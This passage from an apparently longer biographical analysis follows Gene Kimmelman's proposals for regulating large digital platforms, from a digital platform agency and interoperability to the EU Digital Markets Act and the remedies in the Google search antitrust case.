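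In an antitrust case, a court can stop unlawful conduct and sometimes restore the competition that the conduct destroyed, but Kimmelman and Slaiman said judges would consider it excessive to use one violation to open up a whole market. They wanted Congress to create a regulator with broader powers. It could stop platforms from favouring their own products, as Amazon might when it competes with sellers on its marketplace, and ban contracts that force business customers to hand over their customer data. It could also block mergers that antitrust law would miss because the target was too small or the effects too uncertain.

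The most important of these powers was over interoperability, the ability of rival services to connect and exchange data with a dominant one. If Facebook had to connect with a new social network, people could join the newcomer and still reach their friends on Facebook. The newcomer would share Facebook's network effect and could compete on privacy and other things. Kimmelman knew the idea from the AT&T settlement. He and Slaiman pointed out that interoperability could work with or without a breakup of Facebook.

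He developed the proposal at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where he was a Senior Fellow. The center's *Digital Platforms & Democracy* lists him among the fellows of a project that ran from 2018 to 2021, and gives him the senior title on papers dated September 19, 2019, and February 12, 2020. He still held that title when he spoke at the center's panel *The Time Has Come to Regulate Digital Platforms* on October 14, 2020. The exact dates of his fellowship are unclear. He was also at some point a non-resident senior fellow of the German Marshall Fund, according to GMF's *Gene Kimmelman*.

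Kimmelman's two co-authors at Harvard had also spent years on telephone and internet regulation. He had lobbied one of them, Wheeler, over Title II. The other, Phil Verveer, had been the Justice Department's first lead counsel in the AT&T case. In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (August 2020), Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman argued for a digital platform agency, a US regulator with standing authority over large online platforms.

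They thought antitrust was necessary but too slow and uncertain. Their example was the government's case against American Express, which began in October 2010, while Kimmelman was at the Antitrust Division, and ended in defeat at the Supreme Court in June 2018. During such a long case, a platform can keep doing whatever the government objects to, and the market may change so much that the remedy no longer matters. Judges had also narrowed the law over four decades, and antitrust had little to offer on privacy, misinformation or hate speech.

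Wheeler and colleagues proposed that Congress write two old common law duties into a new statute. The first was a duty of care, which requires a business to identify and reduce the harm its products might cause. They cited a 1916 case in which a court held Buick responsible for a defective wooden wheel that another company had made. They would have applied this duty to privacy, because asking users for consent leaves them to protect themselves. The second was a duty to deal, which once obliged the only ferry on a river to carry anyone who wanted to cross. This duty might require a dominant platform to connect with competitors or share the data and technology they need to sell targeted advertising.

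The agency would have three commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for staggered five-year terms, with no more than two from the same party. It would concentrate on the most powerful companies and leave small ones alone. The FTC and the Justice Department would keep their antitrust powers and draw on the new agency's expertise when reviewing mergers and enforcing remedies. Wheeler and colleagues opposed giving the job to the FTC, which already policed everything from funeral homes to robocalls. They also advised against appointing former congressional staff who had no digital experience outside Congress.

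A Code Council of industry and public representatives would draft most of the detailed rules as codes of conduct for particular activities, and the agency would approve and enforce them. If the council produced nothing acceptable, the agency could act on its own. The authors compared this to the way the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. They expected codes written with the companies to adapt faster than ordinary regulations.

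The Code Council looks like the weakest part of the plan. The cable industry had overwhelmed Kimmelman's side at the FCC after 1992, and the council would give the industry a seat from the beginning. Consumer groups would need enough money and technical staff to match the companies on every code. The agency's power to overrule the council is a safeguard only if its commissioners are willing to use it.

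The duty to deal also requires someone to decide what terms are reasonable, and Wheeler and colleagues acknowledged that this was the main obstacle to having courts enforce it. A specialist agency would probably set terms better than a judge, but it would face the same endless disputes as the FCC.

### Breakups and corporate funding

Next TV's *Proposal Envisions Federal 'Digital Platform Agency' to Oversee Rampant Big Tech* described the plan as a possible preview of technology policy under Joe Biden, then the Democratic candidate for president. That concerned another group of reformers, who wanted the next administration to break up the largest platforms. They are often called New Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who warned against the political power of big business. One of them, the law professor Zephyr Teachout, published the book *Break 'Em Up* in July 2020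 and criticised the agency proposal.

The New Brandeisians' main worry about big companies is political as well as economic. Breaking up a platform reduces both its incentive to favour its own products and the money it has to lobby its regulators. But they were not against regulation. An April 2020 paper by Teachout, Matt Stoller and Sarah Miller, cited in Harper's (2021) statement to the House antitrust subcommittee, recommended a "regulated competition approach" to Facebook and Google.

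Kimmelman did not rule out breakups. He accepted that harsher remedies could be justified but thought they would deprive consumers of some benefits, and he preferred to try interoperability. He and his co-authors named YouTube, Instagram and Google's advertising technology as obvious candidates for sale if the companies lost in court. The disagreement was therefore mostly about which remedy to rely on and whether to wait for Congress.

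Later cases support Kimmelman's view that antitrust enforcement is slow. The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025, when a judge found that the company no longer had a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. A year later, the judge refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser and instead told Google to share some search data with competitors. That is close to the duty to deal that Kimmelman wanted, but it came from a court, and Congress has not created the agency he proposed.

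The search case also set off a dispute about Google's funding. A few days after the department filed the case, The American Prospect published "Google's Guardians", in which the journalist David Dayen discussed the agency proposal. The article's introduction predicted that an "ecosystem of Google-funded academics, think tankers and hangers-on" would defend the company. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of Google, noted that in 2012, during Google's lawsuit with Oracle, the company had disclosed major funding of Public Knowledge. This was before Kimmelman arrived, and the disclosure does not show that the money influenced anyone's position.

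Kimmelman's writing in these years is hard to read as a defence of Google. He wanted the company to open its data and advertising technology to competitors, and he and his co-authors urged the government to finish its antitrust investigations "as rapidly as possible". Under Lewis, Public Knowledge promised to keep bringing Congress the stories of entrepreneurs and small businesses as more Americans questioned the dominance of the largest technology companies. A sceptic could still reply that supporting a new agency was easy for a Google-funded group, because Congress was unlikely to create one soon.

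In his interview with Holt, five years before Dayen's article, Kimmelman had defended working with companies. He said, more or less, that advocacy has to be a job and "not just a belief system", and that groups with little power of their own need to borrow some from businesses. He looked for cases where a company's pursuit of profit would also advance something Public Knowledge wanted, and he named Google, Verizon and AT&T as firms he had worked with in this way. He also said that some companies that supported net neutrality at home were paying internet providers abroad for better treatment, and that an ally could make a private deal with the other side within two years. This is a good argument for temporary alliances on particular issues, but it does not cover donations, which a group may come to depend on even after the shared interest has gone.

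## The Justice Department, Harvard and Yale since 2021

A week after the November 2020 election, President-elect Biden's transition announced the teams that would prepare his appointees to take over each federal agency. The Biden-Harris Transition (2020) said the teams would first consult former officials and outside experts, then meet agency staff once the government formally recognised the result. Kimmelman joined the Justice Department team as an unpaid volunteer, according to the list in Talking Points Memo's *Biden-Harris Transition Names Agency Review Teams*. Sarah Miller, one of the New Brandeisians, joined the Treasury team.

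*Public Knowledge Vet Rejoining DOJ Temporarily* (Perlman, 2021) reported on January 21 that Kimmelman was returning to the Department of Justice. He became Senior Counselor to the Associate Attorney General, which Public Knowledge called a "limited duration position". A Bloomberg Law report, summarised in Competition Policy International's *Former Obama Antitrust Official Joins DOJ During Transition*, said he would stay for a few months while Biden's nominees awaited confirmation. Vanita Gupta, the nominee for Associate Attorney General, took office that April. Kimmelman stayed until August 2022, and nobody seems to have explained publicly why the job lasted so much longer than planned.

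Kimmelman's title later changed to Deputy Associate Attorney General, but it is unclear when. Harvard's announcement of his 2024 seminar gives him that title from January 2021, but Public Knowledge's statement shows that he started as senior counselor to Gupta. In mid-2022 The Daily Beast's *DOJ Antitrust Honchos Drew Millions From Google-Backed Groups* still called him her senior counselor. Either the title changed in his last few months at the department or the article used an old one.

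### The Associate Attorney General's office

According to Harvard, he oversaw three parts of the department for Gupta: the Antitrust Division; the Tax Division, which handles tax cases in court; and the US Trustee Program, which monitors bankruptcy cases. "Oversaw" may overstate his role. The department's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Welcomes Antitrust Division Leadership Team* says only that Omeed Assefi, who held the same title under President Trump, "helped supervise" three divisions.

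The title is also easy to confuse with Deputy *Assistant* Attorney General. Six Deputy Assistant Attorneys General help run the Antitrust Division, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leadership*. Kimmelman worked in the office above the Division and did not run it. Acting heads led the Division until the Senate confirmed Jonathan Kanter on November 16, 2021, and Kanter stayed until 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jonathan Kanter* (2024). The two levels are not always separate. In 2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the Division, and Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that he did so without a formal announcement or consulting the Senate.

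Kimmelman was mentioned in a dispute over whether Kanter could work on the department's Google cases. As a private lawyer, Kanter had represented Microsoft, Yelp and other companies with complaints against Google, and in November 2021 Google asked the department to consider removing him from cases involving the company. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Chief Barred From Google Cases Amid Recusal Push* (2022) reported in May that the department had barred him from those cases while it decided whether he should be recused. More than two dozen progressive groups wrote to ask Gupta to reinstate him.

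The Daily Beast then pointed out that Gupta and Kimmelman had both run organisations that took Google's money. Google had been one of Public Knowledge's larger donors for most of Kimmelman's time there. The group listed Google in its "$25,000+" category for most years from 2015 and in a $50,000 category for 2020–2021, without giving exact amounts or upper limits. Public Knowledge paid Kimmelman a total of $1.88 million while he worked there. It said he had cut his ties with the group at the start of 2021 and had received nothing since.

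The question was legitimate, though there is no evidence that Kimmelman took Google's side. The decision was Gupta's, and no report says whether she asked for his advice or what he told her. Competition Policy International's *DOJ's Kanter Cleared to Oversee Google Probes* reports that the department let Kanter work on Google cases more than a year after the company's request. Kimmelman had left by then. Neither the department nor the press has publicly tied him to a specific lawsuit, settlement or policy from this period.

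### Harvard, Yale and the Digital Markets Act

Kimmelman moved to research fellowships at Yale and Harvard. He became a Senior Policy Fellow at Yale's Tobin Center for Economic Policy, and an undated ProMarket author page also connects him with the university's Thurman Arnold Project, which studies competition policy. At the Harvard Kennedy School, he joined the Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government as a research fellow and contributed to its seminars on technology and regulation. He also spoke there in October 2022. A biography for the March 2023 European Conference and Harvard's page from April 2024 list both fellowships. It is unclear whether he still holds either.

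Kimmelman probably did not go back to Public Knowledge. An undated profile from the Federation of American Scientists says he "currently serves" as Public Knowledge's senior adviser, but it leaves out his work under Biden and most likely dates from 2019 or 2020.

His main subject at Harvard was the Digital Markets Act, the European Union law that sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms. The companies it covers are called gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies if it runs a service with more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and has either a market value above €75 billion or three years of annual EU turnover above €7.5 billion. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors' or combine a person's data across services without consent. They must also make certain services interoperable. The Act came into force in November 2022,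 and gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024.

Goldston and Lourenco reported on the October 2022 talk for Harvard's student newspaper in *Former DOJ Official Gene Kimmelman Talks Digital Market Regulation*. Kimmelman called the Act "a welcome pushback" against monopoly in important markets. He expected the big technology companies to follow its rules outside Europe too, because "they can't run two fundamentally different businesses". He conceded that Americans tend to like regulation less than Europeans do, but thought they would come to accept this kind because it gave them more choice. He also said that open debate depends on competition among businesses, an argument he had made during his years of opposing media mergers.

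He made the same case in *ProMarket*, an online publication on competition at the University of Chicago. His first article there, *The Challenges to (Re)forming a Platform Economy for the People* (Ezrachi and Kimmelman, 2020), had welcomed the "awakening" of American antitrust after years of timid enforcement and recommended measured enforcement together with broader regulation. He wrote the second, *Fighting New Antitrust Rules Is a Bad Move for Big Tech*, with Fox and Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist who had been at the Antitrust Division with him. It appeared in the autumn of 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, and addressed the companies directly.

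Fox and colleagues thought Europe's experience showed why case-by-case enforcement was not enough. The European Commission had repeatedly fined platforms, but only after the bad behaviour was entrenched. The platform would design its own remedy, the Commission would usually reject it as inadequate, and the process would begin again. The companies could keep this up for years because they knew far more about their products than the officials did. Ex ante rules were meant to end the cycle. The article advised the companies to cooperate with regulators on both sides of the Atlantic, which would be cheaper than running one business for Europe and another for the United States.

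The companies and their trade groups had spent at least $95 million since 2021 lobbying against American antitrust bills, and another $120 million on political advertisements. Fox and colleagues borrowed a "screaming test" from the scholars Luigi Zingales and Filippo Lancieri, who had proposed that an industry's protests show whether a rule will hurt it. The test is a poor way to judge whether a rule is good, since companies also complain about regulations that would hurt their customers.

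Later events went against the prediction about two businesses. In March 2024 Apple allowed competing app stores on iPhones in the EU but continued to exclude them in the United States. Running different versions of a product turned out to be less of a burden than giving up control of it everywhere. Congress also did not vote on the main platform bill, sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar, before the session ended, although Fox and colleagues had said the only question was when the United States would act. The Act has had more influence on foreign governments. Japan passed a narrower law for smartphones in 2024, and India and Brazil have drafted their own. Kimmelman again discussed Europe's digital rules and their effect on competition in a Harvard seminar on April 15, 2024, and the university published a video of it.

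In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in detail against this kind of law in *A Policymaker's Guide to Digital Antitrust Regulation*. The guide disputes that digital markets inevitably end up with one winner. Many people use both Uber and Lyft, advertisers divide their budgets among several platforms, and Google and Facebook each overtook an earlier leader. ITIF wants evidence of high prices, lower output or less innovation before a government concludes that a market has failed.

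ITIF's more damaging criticism is that the Act bans some practices outright, so a gatekeeper cannot defend them by showing that users benefit. Its example is Google's integration of Search and Maps. To comply with the Act, Google stopped linking maps in its European search results to Google Maps, which irritated many users. Kimmelman and Slaiman had treated this kind of integration as a reason competitors could not catch up, but it is also a useful service that a flat ban might take away.

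The argument about earlier leaders is weaker. Google overtook its predecessors when web search was a few years old, which doesn't show how easily someone could displace it after two decades. ITIF's objections are also stronger against the European law than against Kimmelman's own proposal for a digital platform agency, whose codes could have made allowances for features that people like. But that flexibility would have led to the long argument with each company that the Digital Markets Act was designed to avoid.

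### Google's search defaults

Kimmelman's third *ProMarket* article was about the government's lawsuit over Google Search. He wrote it with seven European and American scholars, including Scott Morton and the economist Jacques Crémer. *ProMarket* published it in 2024, after the autumn 2023 trial and before the August 2024 ruling.

Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. Users could change the setting, and Google argued that they stayed because it had the best product. The article explains why many people might stay anyway. To switch, a user has to know that other search engines exist and that the setting can be changed, and then find a worthwhile alternative. Some people take the default as a recommendation. Others mean to change it but put it off because the steps are fiddly. The effect can be very large in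 other settings, such as organ donation, where 99 per cent of people take part when they are donors unless they opt out, compared with 12 per cent when they have to register.

Google seems to have believed in this effect, since it apparently paid Apple over $18 billion a year, or 36 per cent of the revenue from search advertising on Apple devices. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the Justice Department, estimated that Google could lose up to a third of its queries if competitors had the defaults instead.

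The article also compares market shares. Microsoft's Bing had under 5 per cent of searches in browsers where Google was the default, but nearly 80 per cent in Microsoft's own Edge. That comparison exaggerates the power of defaults, because people who dislike Microsoft's products have probably already replaced Edge with Chrome. In the EU in 2017, Google handled at least 90 per cent of searches on Android phones and no more than 20 per cent on Windows phones. This comparison has the same problem, since few people bought Windows phones and those who did may have been unusual.

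A change in the default for the same population is better evidence. The article mentions Russia, where Google's share on mobile devices fell from over 60 per cent to about 40 per cent after regulators required a choice screen, which asks users to pick a search engine when they set up a phone. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) later attributed a loss of over 10 percentage points in Google's share to such interventions in Russia and Turkey, but less than 1 point in the European Economic Area. Russians already knew and used another search engine, Yandex. Changing a default probably has much less effect where people have no familiar alternative.

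Defaults matter more in search because they keep users from Google's competitors, and a search engine improves by learning from what people type and click. These gains shrink as it grows. Google would work well with either 90 or 96 per cent of the market, while Bing would be noticeably better with 8 per cent than with 2. A small shift in users could therefore help a competitor to improve and attract more of them. A newcomer also cannot win people over with a discount, since search is already free. ITIF's *US v. Google* (2024) questioned whether behavioural economics was the right way to analyse the case.

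Judge Amit Mehta found it persuasive, and on August 5, 2024, he ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *The Google search antitrust case is a triumph for behavioral economics* described his reliance on evidence about defaults as a turning point. But Abrams, writing about the contracts, noted that several scholars accused Mehta of using too lenient a test for whether Google's conduct had caused its monopoly.

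Kimmelman and his co-authors had offered the court several remedies and acknowledged their faults. Ending exclusive contracts would let phone makers choose a default search engine, but Google would probably win any auction for that position because it was already popular and rich. Banning Google from bidding would prevent that but leave some people with a search engine they did not want. A choice screen would let users decide, but they could not judge a search engine from one line of advertising, and many would pick the name they knew. Sharing data about queries and clicks would help competitors improve without making Google worse.

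The structural remedies went further. Google could transfer its index, the constantly updated record of what is on the web, to an independent non-profit that would charge every search engine for access. It could also lose Android, the source of its power over phone makers. The article did not propose the sale of Chrome, which Mehta later refused to order. He announced his remedies in September 2025 and settled the remaining terms that December.

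| Remedy discussed in the article | Mehta's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|
| End exclusive default contracts | Ordered |
| Stop Google from paying for defaults | Refused, but limited default contracts to one year |
| Require choice screens | Refused |
| Share query and click data | Ordered in part, for qualified competitors |
| Separate or open the web index | Refused to separate it, but ordered Google to share some index data |
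| Sell Android | Refused |

Under the decision, Google can keep winning the defaults by paying more than anyone else, which the article had warned about. Annual contracts give competitors more chances to bid but no more money to bid with, so the shared data is the main hope for new competition. The article had recommended leaving this kind of work to a regulator, because courts are badly equipped to monitor a company for years. Mehta set up a technical committee to help enforce his order.

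Mehta held back partly because chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to compete with Google. By contrast, Kimmelman and his co-authors had argued in their 2024 article that generative AI might allow someone to challenge Google, but only if the challenger could reach customers. They expected an AI search engine to gain users faster once phone makers were free to promote it. Mehta did address part of this concern by applying his ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini chatbot as well. The article's remarks on AI and competition appear to be all that Kimmelman has published on the subject.

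Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing requirements in the meantime. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.
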